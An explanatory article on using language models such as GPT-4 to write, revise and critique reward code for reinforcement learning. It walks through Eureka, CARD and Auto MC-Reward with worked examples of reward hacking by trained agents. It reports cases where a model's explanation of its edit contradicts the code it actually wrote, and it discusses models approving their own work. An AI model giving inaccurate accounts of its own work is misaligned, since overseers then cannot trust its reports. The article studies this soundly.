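# Language models that write and critique their own reward functions

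## What does it mean for one language model to write and judge a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries an action, receives a number, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. The rule that produces those numbers is the reward function. In recent years, researchers have used large language models to write it. The model reads a description of the task and writes the reward function as a short program, known as reward code. Often the same model, or a related one, then reads the code or the training results and proposes changes.

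People want help designing rewards because they find it hard. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal. The paper introduced Eureka, one of the best-known systems for automating this work.

### A key, a door and a goal

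One small task illustrates most of the basic ideas. MiniGrid is a collection of grid worlds for reinforcement learning research. The Farama Foundation's documentation page for one of them, *Door Key*, gives the mission as "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal".

The agent is the program that moves through the grid. At each step it sees the squares in front of it and picks an action, such as turning, moving forward, picking something up or opening a door. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it sees. In practice, the policy is a neural network that training adjusts. A trajectory is the record of every state and action in one attempt.

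The task has its own reward function. The agent gets 0 unless it reaches the goal, and then it gets 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). The 8×8 version allows 640 steps. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the rewards for two routes on that grid. A direct path of 18 steps earns 0.9747, and a path of 28 steps earns 0.9606.

A reward like this is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. An agent that starts out moving at random may never pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal in the right order, so it sees a long run of zeros and has nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives informative numbers along the way. Adding intermediate rewards to a sparse one, so that the agent can learn before it first completes the task, is reward shaping. Here is a shaped reward for the key task:

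```python
def reward_fn(action, task_reward, event, memory):
    total = task_reward            # 0 until the agent reaches the goal
    if event == "picked up key" and "key" not in memory:
        total += 0.20              # once per attempt
        memory.add("key")
    if event == "opened door" and "door" not in memory:
        total += 0.25              # once per attempt
        memory.add("door")
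    if action == FORWARD:
        total += 0.02              # every time
    return total
```

It looks sensible, and its parts are realistic. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rewards for this same task. The 0.20 and 0.25 come from one of the functions it wrote, and the 0.02 comes from another. The problem is the last bonus. Suppose that 12 of the 18 steps on the direct route are moves forward, and compare that route with an agent that walks around a block of four squares, alternating a move forward with a turn, until time runs out.

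| Behaviour | Goal | Key and door | Moving forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, 18 steps | 0.97 | 0.45 | 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 | 1.66 |
| Circling for 640 steps, no key | 0 | 0 | 320 × 0.02 = 6.40 | 6.40 |

Circling is worth nearly four times as much as finishing.

These totals count a reward at step 600 the same as a reward at step 1, but learning algorithms usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number a little below 1. Setting γ = 0.99, as Wang and colleagues did, narrows the gap but doesn't remove the problem. For an agent one move from the goal on the direct route, stepping onto the goal brings 0.9747 + 0.02, or about 0.99, and turning away to walk the small circle also brings about 0.99. But the code rewards the forward action whether or not the agent moves, so the agent can instead face a wall and keep pressing forward.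 A bonus of 0.02 at every step has a discounted value of 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, roughly double the value of finishing. Any forward bonus above about 0.01 makes pressing forward against the wall worth more than finishing.

An agent that ends up circling has learned what the reward function rewards. This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns high reward without achieving what the task's designer intended. The reward total doesn't show the problem, since 6.40 looks better than 1.66. Detecting it requires a success metric, a separate measure of whether the agent did the task. Here the obvious metric is the share of attempts that reach the goal. The agent that Wang and colleagues trained with the real forward bonus did walk in circles, and it reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts.

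### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Circling agents are an old problem. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent learning to ride a bicycle a bonus for progress, and it rode in circles to collect the bonus again and again. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits that failure with motivating the main theoretical result on shaping. It came a year later, when Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that lack a particular form:

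F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s' is the state after it. The potential, Φ, assigns each state a number for how promising it is. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back.

For the key task, let the potential Φ be 0 before the agent has the key, 0.20 while it carries the key to the door, 0.45 once the door is open, and 0 again when the attempt ends. With γ = 0.99, picking up the key earns the agent 0.99 × 0.20 − 0 = 0.198. Each further step with the key while the door is closed adds 0.99 × 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.002, a small penalty for delay. Opening the door earns 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.2455. When the attempt ends, at the goal or because time has run out, the potential falls to 0 and the agent loses 0.45. By contrast, one of the model-written functions in Wang and colleagues' experiments rewarded delay by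 adding 0.01 for each step spent holding the key, which comes to 6 over 600 steps.

To see why no policy can profit from such bonuses, write out their discounted sum over an attempt of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The potential at the end is 0, so the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt started. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount, and the best policy under the task reward is still the best. In the key task the starting potential is 0, so the bonuses add up to zero over any attempt, whether the agent finishes or circles.

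Shaping rewards can still help because they arrive early. Following a 2003 result by Wiewiora, Bahrpeyma explains that for a simple learner that keeps a table of values, potential-based shaping amounts to starting the table at Φ instead of zero. The agent begins with a hint about which states are good. There is much less theory about whether a particular hint speeds up learning.

The guarantee requires the final potential to be zero, or at least independent of the agent's actions. Otherwise, the leftover term could favour one way of ending over another. The classical result also assumes that Φ stays fixed during training. If Φ changes, the guarantee can still hold, but only if each step's bonus uses the version of Φ in force when the agent left the old state for that state's potential, and the version in force when it arrived at the new state for the new one's. Bahrpeyma notes that potential-based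 bonuses are the only state-to-state bonuses that are safe in every possible environment. Others may be harmless in a given environment, but someone has to check that they are.

Language models rarely write rewards in this form. Wang and colleagues did not require it, and they state that their generated rewards carry no such guarantee. Even the one-time bonuses for the key and the door, which an agent cannot collect twice, can change which trajectories it prefers. A sample of Eureka's output, for a robot hand turning an object, adds 0.5 times a rotation term to 0.3 times a distance term and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty on spinning speed. The agent receives this sum at each step, with no potentials to cancel. Code like this also replaces the task reward, whereas shaping would add to it. Bahrpeyma points out that the guarantee is then undefined unless someone shows how the new reward relates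 to the old task.

### The reward design problem

If the form of a reward guarantees nothing, the natural test is to train an agent on it and see what happens. Singh, Lewis and colleagues formalized this idea in 2010 in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, which proposed searching a space of reward functions for the one whose trained agent scores highest on a separate fitness function. In their evolutionary analogy, fitness stands for reproductive success and reward for whatever an animal finds rewarding in itself, which may be connected to reproduction closely or only very loosely. The best reward to learn from therefore need not resemble the ultimate goal.

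Ma and colleagues adapted this to code. Their version has four ingredients: a world with its states, actions and rules of change; a space of possible reward functions; a learning algorithm that turns a reward function into a policy; and a fitness function that gives any policy a score. A language model receives a sentence describing the task, and the aim is to output the reward code R that maximises

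Score(Train(R))

Train is the learning algorithm and Score is the success metric. A reward can't be judged apart from the algorithm that learns from it, and Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can do well or badly depending on the algorithm and its settings. Finding out how good a reward is takes a training run, which in Wang and colleagues' grid-world experiments meant 3,000 attempts at the task. The designer may also see only the number Score returns for a given policy, not the formula behind it, and can't tell from a single number what went wrong. To deal with this, Eureka generates rewards in batches and uses training statistics to revise the best one.

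Score also has to stay separate from R. If we ranked reward functions by how much reward their agents collected, the function with the forward bonus would easily beat the plain task reward, and multiplying its bonuses by ten would make it look ten times better. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) states the same search problem but allows the metric to come from either a person or an automatic procedure. If that procedure is itself a language model, Score is much less separate from R.

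### Two meanings of "actor" and "critic"

Some papers call the model that writes the reward the "actor" and the model that judges it the "critic." Both words already meant something else in reinforcement learning.

In ordinary actor-critic learning, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards. Both are parts of the agent, and both change during training. The critic predicts the reward but doesn't assess whether it suits the task. If the agent is supposed to open a door, but the reward function gives it 2 for pressing forward against a wall, a well-trained value function will correctly predict 2.

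Singh and colleagues warned about a related confusion in 2010, since reinforcement learning researchers also use "critic" for the part of the environment that gives the reward. It is safer to call a language model a designer when it writes reward code and a critic when it judges the code or the resulting behaviour. The model doesn't choose the agent's actions in either role. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists "reward designer" and "decision-maker" as separate jobs that a language model can do. Reward design also happens much less often than decision-making. Wang and colleagues needed one to four model calls to design a reward, while the agent took actions throughout thousands of attempts. Their training algorithm, PPO, normally uses a value function, which is also called a critic, so a single system can easily contain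 both that critic and a language model critic.

### Who judges, and what they judge

The same model can write and critique a reward in different ways. It may write the reward and then, in the same conversation, get a new prompt to look for faults, with its earlier reasoning still in its context. Or the critic may be a second copy with identical weights and a fresh context that contains only the task description and the reward code. Both count as self-critique, but critique by a different model with different training does not.

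Wang and colleagues found that in code generated for MiniGrid, the designer sometimes treated the action numbers as directions of travel, although action 0 means "turn left". A critic in the same conversation may follow the designer's earlier reasoning. A fresh copy doesn't see that reasoning, but it learned about MiniGrid from the same training data and may well make the same mistake. A different model might avoid it, though nothing ensures that. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that improve AI agents through written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) conclude that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that produced the work. They add that even a debate among several models helps only if the models really differ.

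What a critic is given to review matters as much as which model does the reviewing. A critic given only the code can look for syntax errors, wrong action numbers and bonuses that repeat without limit before any training. A careful reader would probably catch the forward bonus above this way. From trajectories or training statistics, a critic can detect that the agent collects 6.40 per attempt and almost never reaches the goal. That would reveal a fault that looked harmless in the code, but it requires a training run.

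It is harder to judge whether the objective matches the request, and neither the code nor the trajectories are enough alone. Tayal and colleagues list this as a separate requirement. Feedback that goes into reward code has to reflect what the person originally meant, as well as compile and run. In the key task, if the metric is the share of attempts that reach the goal, an agent that wanders about and reaches it on step 640 counts as a full success. Under the task's own reward, it receives 0.1, compared with 0.97 for the direct route. The mission text does not mention speed, so a critic has to find out what the person wanted the agent for to determine which score is right.

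## How does a model revise reward code after seeing training results?

Most systems that use language models for reward design work in a loop, because testing a reward function takes a training run. The model writes reward code, an agent trains on it, a program summarizes the training run in a few lines of text, and the model uses that summary to write new code. Later researchers have most often copied or criticized Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4.

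### One run of Eureka

GPT-4 first receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, excluding any reward code it came with. A script cuts the source code down to the part that computes the agent's observations. This keeps the prompt short and shows the model which variables it can use, such as the position of a robot hand's fingertips or the spin of the object it holds. The prompt contains generic coding tips but no example rewards, and it requires the reward function to return each component separately along with the total.

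From this one prompt, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of each other. Some crash, but in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one function in the first batch ran. A separate agent then trains on each working function, and a human-written success metric scores the trained agents. The metric is forward progress for a running humanoid, and whether the door has moved past a set point for a robot arm opening a cabinet.

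The candidate with the highest score goes forward. Scores within a batch can vary widely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, shows one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task with eight candidates. All eight passed the checks before training, but the success rates of the trained agents ranged from 0% to 89%.

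At about ten points during training, Eureka records the value of every reward component, the success metric and the average length of an attempt. It prints these as lists, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. Ma and colleagues call this text "reward reflection", although it comes from a fixed template, not the model. GPT-4 reads the lists and the best-performing code, comments on the lists, and writes 16 new versions of the code. Its comments are self-critique because it also wrote the code being revised.

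Ma and colleagues did five independent runs per task, each with five such rounds. This produced 400 candidate reward functions per task, and each one with working code was used to train an agent. They then trained five more agents on the final reward and averaged their scores.

In Eureka, the model's context holds only the best reward function from the latest batch and that function's training statistics. The next revision starts from that function even if the batch was worse than the previous one. Eureka separately stores the best reward function found so far and returns it at the end.

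### The rules in the feedback prompt

The component lists are meant to show which part of the code needs changing, and the prompt includes three rules for reading them:

1. If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the entire reward function.
2. If a component's values barely change during training, the learning algorithm can't optimise it as written. Change its scale or its temperature, rewrite it, or discard it. (The temperature is a number inside an exponential that sets how sharply the component responds.)
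3. If one component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

The prompt requires GPT-4 to go through every component this way before writing any code. GPT-4 therefore identifies the problems itself, but it looks for signs that people specified in the prompt.

This example applies the rules to the key-and-door task, using the reward function that pays 0.20 for the key, 0.25 for the door and 0.02 for every forward action. The training averages per attempt below are made up, but the final ones match the circling agent's results.

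| Per attempt | Start | 25% of training | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Key bonus | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Door bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward bonus | 1.80 | 3.90 | 5.60 | 6.30 | 6.40 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training went well judged by the total reward alone, which rises from 1.82 to 6.40. The success rate triggers the first rule, and the size of the forward bonus triggers the third.

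The second rule is riskier here because it would allow the model to discard the door bonus, which is flat because the agent never reaches the door. Removing it would take away one of the few signals that lead towards the goal. The key row is more informative. The agent picked up the key in about 15% of early attempts (0.03 ÷ 0.20), then stopped as the forward bonus grew. A good critic would conclude that the forward bonus is drawing the agent away from the key.

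The model also has to get the size of the correction right. Halving the forward bonus to 0.01 isn't enough, because pressing forward against a wall would still be worth slightly more than finishing. A bonus of 0.002 lowers the discounted value of pressing against the wall from 2 to 0.2, which is low enough. Deleting the bonus would also fix the problem, but then the agent would get no reward until it happened to find the key. The model can't tell from the table which of these two revisions is better. Eureka would train agents on both and keep whichever scored higher.

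Wang and colleagues logged a sequence of revisions on this task, for one random seed, in which success rose from 29% to 99%. The first revision added rewards for exploring, because the bonuses for the key and the door had not been enough, and the second increased both kinds of bonus. Their feedback prompt was more explicit than Eureka's, as it listed the detected faults and included a warning against adding bonuses at every step.

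### When the explanation and the edit disagree

Ma and colleagues printed several of GPT-4's revisions in full, and in some of them the new code doesn't do what the accompanying explanation describes.

In one task, two robot hands pass an object from palm to palm. The starting reward, which a person had written, depends on the object's distance from its target, d, and its rotation error, θ:

exp(−10d − 0.2θ)

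During training d fell from 0.41 to 0.21 while θ stayed at about 2.2. GPT-4 correctly noted that the rotation term was flat and proposed to make the reward more sensitive to rotation. Its new function, after simplifying, was:

exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ)

This halves the coefficient on rotation. Success rose anyway, from 33% to 64%.

Something similar happened with a running humanoid. The reward for posture stayed near 3.3 throughout training, while the reward for speed grew from about 1 to over 200. GPT-4 noted that the posture term was flat and raised its temperature from 1 to 10. At the body heights implied by the log, this change makes the term even flatter, shrinking its range from about 0.3 to about 0.01. But GPT-4 also raised the temperature of the speed term, which reduces that term from around 200 to around 3, and added a penalty for using energy. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

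The model doesn't always follow the revision rules. On a task with a kettle and a bucket, the success rate was zero at every checkpoint, so under the first rule GPT-4 should have rewritten the reward completely. Instead, it kept the same three components and changed their scales and weights. GPT-4's reward led to a 91% success rate, compared with 11% for the human reward.

Eureka can still work when the model's explanations are wrong, because it chooses among candidate reward functions using only the success metric. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the earlier code.

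### How well did it work?

In 2023, Ma and colleagues evaluated Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, a physics simulator that runs many copies of an environment in parallel, and 20 came from Dexterity, a set of tasks for two robot hands. They compared Eureka's reward functions with those written by the benchmarks' designers.

The Eureka paper reports that its method outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure seems to include ties.

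They also give an average normalized improvement of 52%. The score behind it is

(Eureka − Sparse) ÷ |Human − Sparse|

where each name stands for the success metric reached by agents trained on that reward, and "Sparse" means training directly on the success metric. A score of 1 equals the human reward. For the average, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. They had good reason to, since one of Eureka's cabinet-opening rewards scored 11.98 and would have dominated the result.

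The comparison is biased in both directions. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards and keep whichever did best on the metric later used to evaluate it, while the human rewards were used as published. I read the result as showing that a large automated search beat the rewards people had published. It doesn't show how an expert would have done with 400 training runs and the same metric.

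To test the component lists, Ma and colleagues removed them from the feedback and left only the values of the success metric. The average normalized score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops for the robots with the most complicated state. Both versions of Eureka revised and selected in the same way, so this ablation isolates the effect of the component lists. It doesn't measure how much revision adds over drawing more first attempts, which would take a different control.

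The finding has not carried over cleanly to newer models and other tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilt 14 published methods in one framework, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards, and tested 30 design choices on nine robot tasks. The study found that only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each agent from the point in training where it collected the most of its own reward
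- giving the designer feedback in summarized form
- using task success as the score
- showing the designer four turns of history

Feedback on individual components was not among them. This doesn't refute the original 2023 ablation, because the tasks, model and learning setup all differ. But the 28.6% figure is specific to GPT-4 on nine Isaac tasks, so the same benefit can't be assumed today. The benefit of a four-turn history is also evidence against Eureka's practice of keeping only the last winning reward function.

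### One candidate at a time

*Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) appeared shortly before Eureka and used a simpler loop, also with GPT-4. Its prompt describes the robot, the task and the available variables in words, whereas Eureka's supplies source code. GPT-4 writes a single reward, an agent trains on it, and the researchers' program tests the agent on 100 attempts. The feedback opens with a verdict of "good" or "bad", then gives a summary of training, measurements such as average speed, and the success rate.

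A reward is "good" if the success rate passes 95%. People wrote the condition that counts as success, so the model does not decide which rewards are good. A running four-legged robot, for example, has to hold at least 2 metres per second from 0.8 seconds until the end of a 5-second test, drift no more than 2 metres sideways, and keep its body at a height of at least half a metre. The loop stops at the first "good" reward or after five revisions.

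Song and colleagues tested it on nine tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small drone. The first reward gave 100% success on two tasks, 10% on the running task and 0% on the other six. After revision, success rates ranged from 85% to 100%. The revised rewards equalled or beat a manually designed reward on every task except pushing a ball into a hole, where the revised reward reached 93% and the manual one 95%.

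In the log for the running task, GPT-4's first reward added up terms for forward speed, staying upright, moving straight and not turning, and the robot favoured balance over speed. GPT-4 then doubled the weight on forward speed and added a penalty for large joint movements, which raised success from 10% to 90%. Next it doubled the penalty for sideways and vertical motion, and success reached 98%. Song and colleagues say this last revision also increased the penalty for large joint movements, but the printed code makes that penalty about 14% weaker, because it divides the size of the movements by 2.74 instead of 2.36.

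Much of the revision consists of adjusting numbers. On the ball-pushing task, five revisions raised the overall weight of the reward for getting the ball near the hole from 0.4 to 0.5, 1.2, 2.1, 2.8 and 4.0. The logged success rates were 0%, 0%, 10%, 82%, 90% and 91%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, across the methods it tested, most generated rewards are weighted sums, later rounds mainly tune the coefficients, and each extra round tends to bring less improvement. It also measured the distance between the generated rewards and the benchmarks' own, using a measure that ignores potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and task in one benchmark, the distance shrank significantly in 1 and grew in 10, so the agents' improvement did not come from the code converging on what a human had written.

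### Tuning four weights in a racing game

If revision mostly means adjusting coefficients, a system could let the model change only those. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, did this in a racing game with OpenAI's o3. People had already written four reward components, for speed, leaving the road, position across the lane and following the track. In each round, o3 chose only the components' weights. Its prompt included an explanation of what each weight does and how to adjust it, along with all earlier weights and their results.

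A human expert did the same job with the same information, which was numbers only, with no video for either of them. Each round's success rate is the share of test laps that the car completed without crashing or running out of time:

| Round | o3 | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any feedback) | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
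| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

Nearly all of o3's gain came from the first round of feedback. The later changes were small enough to be noise. Each figure combines 50 test laps for each of five random seeds, and results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points in the expert's fifth round.

The expert's best reward beat o3's best by 13 points, with almost equal lap times of 850 steps for the expert and 855 for o3, but the expert's last reward was far worse than o3's last. The printed log that matches the expert's results shows that the expert had raised the penalty for leaving the road from 50 to 100, which made the cars so slow that about half the attempts timed out. A selection step like Eureka's would have discarded that round and returned the earlier 93.6% reward. Afonso and colleagues' loop has no such step. Its prompt asks the model to return to a more successful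 run if a change makes things worse, but leaves that choice to the model.

### What the model decides and what measurement decides

The three loops look alike from a distance, but they give outside measurement quite different amounts of power.

| | Eureka | Song and colleagues | Afonso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes | The whole reward function | The whole reward function | Four weights |
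| Candidates per round | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| People provide | Environment code, success metric, rules for reading the feedback | List of variables, success condition, 95% threshold | Reward components, performance metrics, advice on each weight |
| The model judges | What is wrong with the winner and how to change it | What is wrong and how to change it | What to change, and which earlier weights to go back to |
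| Measurement decides | Which candidate survives | When to stop | Nothing by itself; the model only reads the results |

In all three, a mistaken diagnosis wastes training time, but the model can't declare a failed reward a success, because people defined success beforehand. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* considers this reliance on a human definition a serious limitation of Eureka, which can't work out for itself what good performance is. Some later systems have a model define success as well. But the outside metric is the most reassuring part of the design for someone worried about a model approving its own work.

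A model can use training results to correct its reward code only if the metrics reveal the fault. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, ran Eureka with the newer GPT-5 on a task where a simulated humanoid had to push a package gently to a target. The humanoid threw the package instead, which counted as a success. Neither the success rate nor the values of the reward components distinguish a throw from a push, so the feedback didn't show that the reward needed correcting.

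Video can supply some of the information missing from the reward code and training statistics. *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Narin, 2024) tests this by giving the same code and statistics to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, with and without frames of the agent moving. With the frames, the final score rose from 3.38 to 6.13 for a four-legged "ant" and from 4.81 to 5.42 for a humanoid. These results cover only two agents, and Narin presents the work as a proof of concept.

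Ma and colleagues had tried replacing the automatic summary with a person's comments on the behaviour, in a task where a humanoid had to run. GPT-4 revised the reward after each comment. The first agent moved in squat jumps, the second waddled with its body low, and the third hopped on one foot. At one point the person had to tell GPT-4 to restore a penalty it had dropped. The final agent scored worse on the success metric than the one from the ordinary loop because it ran a little slower. But when 20 people who had not worked on the project compared videos of the two, a large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments.

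## What can a model check before training an agent?

Eureka tests each reward by training an agent on it, up to 400 times per task. Some faults can be found without a training run. A model can read the reward code, a program can run it for a few steps, and old recordings can be scored with the new reward to see what it would have rewarded. These checks take little compute compared with training, but each misses faults that can ruin a training run.

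### Reading the code in Minecraft

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used different prompts to give GPT-4 three jobs in the video game Minecraft. The Reward Designer writes the reward code, the Reward Critic reviews that code before training, and the Trajectory Analyzer reads records of failed attempts after training and suggests changes. Because the same model does all three jobs, both the review and the analysis are self-critique.

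In Li and colleagues' most detailed test, the agent has to find diamond ore in Minecraft. It starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe and has up to 60,000 steps to get close to a diamond. Diamonds are rare, and there is a lot of lava, which kills the agent. Li and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate recordings of another Minecraft program, and the imitating agent already succeeds in 38.9% of attempts.

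The Designer's prompt describes the task, the names of the game's blocks and the information available to the reward function. That information includes the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, the agent's health and its past positions. The prompt leaves out strategy, so it doesn't mention avoiding lava. Before writing any code, the Designer has to explain its reasoning in comments at the top, including ways the agent might fail. The Critic can then compare the code with these comments.

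The Designer writes two functions. One, called *sparse*, covers reaching the goal or a disaster such as dying, and the other, called *dense*, covers progress along the way. The system ignores the size of the numbers they return and keeps only the signs:

R = 1 × sgn(sparse) + 0.1 × sgn(dense)

Here sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An agent that makes progress gets 0.1 for that step, one that finds a diamond while making progress gets 1.1, and one that dies while making progress gets −0.9.

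Li and colleagues wanted the model to think about which situations matter and leave the numbers alone. That seems wise, since much of the revision in other systems consists of adjusting weights. But the formula limits only how much reward an agent can collect in one step, not how often it can collect it, so it doesn't rule out the fault that made the agent in the key-and-door task walk in circles. With the same discount factor of 0.99, collecting the dense reward at every step forever gives a discounted total of 10, about ten times as much as finding a diamond immediately.

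The Critic looks for syntax errors, then checks whether the code does what the comments describe, meets the stated requirements and fits the facts of the game. If it finds a fault, it writes a critique and the Designer revises the code. This cycle runs up to three times. In the published pseudocode, a reward that fails the third review goes to training after one more revision without being checked again, so the Critic can't block a reward.

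Li and colleagues give an example of what this review can catch. The agent keeps dying in lava, so the Designer adds a penalty, but writes "magma" where the game's name for the block is "lava". A made-up version of the mistake might look like this:

```python
# Penalise the agent for getting close to lava
if nearest_distance.get("magma", 100) < 3:
    return -1
```

Python runs this without an error, but the lookup never finds any lava, so the agent never receives the penalty. After training, the statistics would show the agent still dying in lava, as they would if the penalty were too weak. A designer working from those statistics might raise the penalty, train again and see no change. A critic given the comment, the code and the list of block names can find the mistake before the agent is trained.

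Other errors, such as indexing past the end of a list, appear only when the code runs. The system then sends Python's error message back to the Designer.

### The agent that looked away

Reading a reward function's code is a poor way to predict how an agent will respond to it. Li and colleagues describe three revisions of the diamond reward, each prompted by something the agent did.

The initial code rewarded the agent for moving, and the agent moved back and forth on the spot. The Designer changed the code to reward visiting new places. The agent still died in lava, even though the reward already penalised lost health, so the Designer added a penalty for keeping lava in view. The agent then learned to look up or down, where it couldn't see the lava, which avoided the penalty but also stopped it from exploring. In the last revision the Designer limited how far the agent could tilt its view,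 and the agent began to turn left or right, away from the lava, and keep searching.

The lava penalty is the most interesting of these because its code had no error like "magma". The code did what its comments described, and penalising lava is a reasonable response to deaths in lava. But the reward function had access only to visible blocks, and the agent controlled which blocks were visible. A very careful reader might have predicted this problem, but the Critic's review didn't prevent it.

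The Trajectory Analyzer, which did find it, reads only the last 32 steps of each of ten failed attempts. That is enough to show an agent walking into lava, but it is much less useful when an agent fails slowly over 60,000 steps. Li and colleagues say the analyzer can miss an agent that circles around lava or never explores new areas.

They measured what each part contributes by removing the Critic, the Analyzer or both:

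| Parts in use | Success | Deaths | Escapes from lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 35.1% | 58.2% | 30.4% |
| Designer and Critic | 40.5% | 49.3% | 40.7% |
| Designer and Analyzer | 43.1% | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| All three | 45.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% |

Used alone, the Critic adds 5.4 percentage points and the Analyzer adds 8.0. Adding the Critic to the Analyzer gains only 2.1 more, which could be noise because the table has no error bars. It makes sense that the two checks overlap, since a penalty that never applies will eventually show up in the agent's behaviour, but the Critic can find it one training run earlier.

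The best argument for the Critic is that training on the Designer's unreviewed code made the agent worse. The imitating agent succeeded in 38.9% of attempts before any training on a generated reward, and in 35.1% after training on the unreviewed code. With the Critic's review, training raised the success rate slightly.

### Replaying old attempts under a new reward

A reward function can be tested without training a new agent if recordings of an old agent's behaviour exist. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system built around this idea. GPT-4 writes the reward code, and an ordinary program called the Evaluator, rather than a language model, produces the feedback on it.

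CARD first runs new code briefly to see if it crashes. If it does, CARD discards the code and asks the model for another version, up to ten times. Sun and colleagues chose this over asking for a repair because a model may change the reward's logic to get rid of an error message. In their tests, 12% of CARD's reward functions failed to run, compared with 17% of Eureka's and 48% of Text2Reward's. Text2Reward is an earlier system, which they ran without its optional human feedback.

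The more unusual check is trajectory preference evaluation. After training the first agent, CARD records 100 attempts and which ones succeeded. When GPT-4 revises the reward, the Evaluator calculates what each recorded attempt would have earned under the new code. Successful attempts should earn more than failed ones.

Success often ends an attempt early, while a failed attempt runs until time is up and has more steps in which to collect reward. Sun and colleagues therefore divide by length. For an attempt τ with T steps, the score is

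G(τ) = (1/T) × Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)

where r is the new reward function and γ the discount factor. They call a reward *order-preserving* if the lowest-scoring success still beats the highest-scoring failure. In practice they relax this, and a reward passes if successes beat failures in more than 80% of comparisons.

Here is a small example with made-up numbers and no discounting. A robot arm has to open a drawer, and CARD has four recordings.

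| Recorded attempt | Steps | Draft reward: total | Per step | With success bonus: total | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success A | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Success B | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 110 | 0.55 |
| Failure C | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Failure D | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | 150 | 0.30 |

Under the draft reward, successful attempt A scores higher than both failures, C and D, but successful attempt B scores higher than only D. Perhaps the arm in attempt C hovered next to the handle and collected a reward for being close. Three of the four comparisons are correct (75%), so the draft fails. CARD skips the training run and tells GPT-4 how often successes scored higher than failures, with details of two of the attempts. If GPT-4 then adds a one-time bonus of 30 for opening the drawer, all four comparisons are correct and training goes ahead.

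Sun and colleagues describe a real case much like this one, in which a robot arm had to unlock a door. GPT-4 first revised the reward function based on training results, but the revision made no difference. After feedback from the preference test, GPT-4 added a large reward for completing the task, changed the reward for gripping and removed a term for rotation. The success rate then rose considerably.

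### What the ranking test misses

The test can only compare recorded behaviour. If no earlier agent had looked at the ceiling to avoid seeing lava, the test couldn't show that the new penalty encourages it. The test also needs both successes and failures. The first reward is always used for training unchecked, and if the first agent never succeeds, there is nothing to rank. CARD doesn't need an expert's reward function, but somebody still has to define a success metric.

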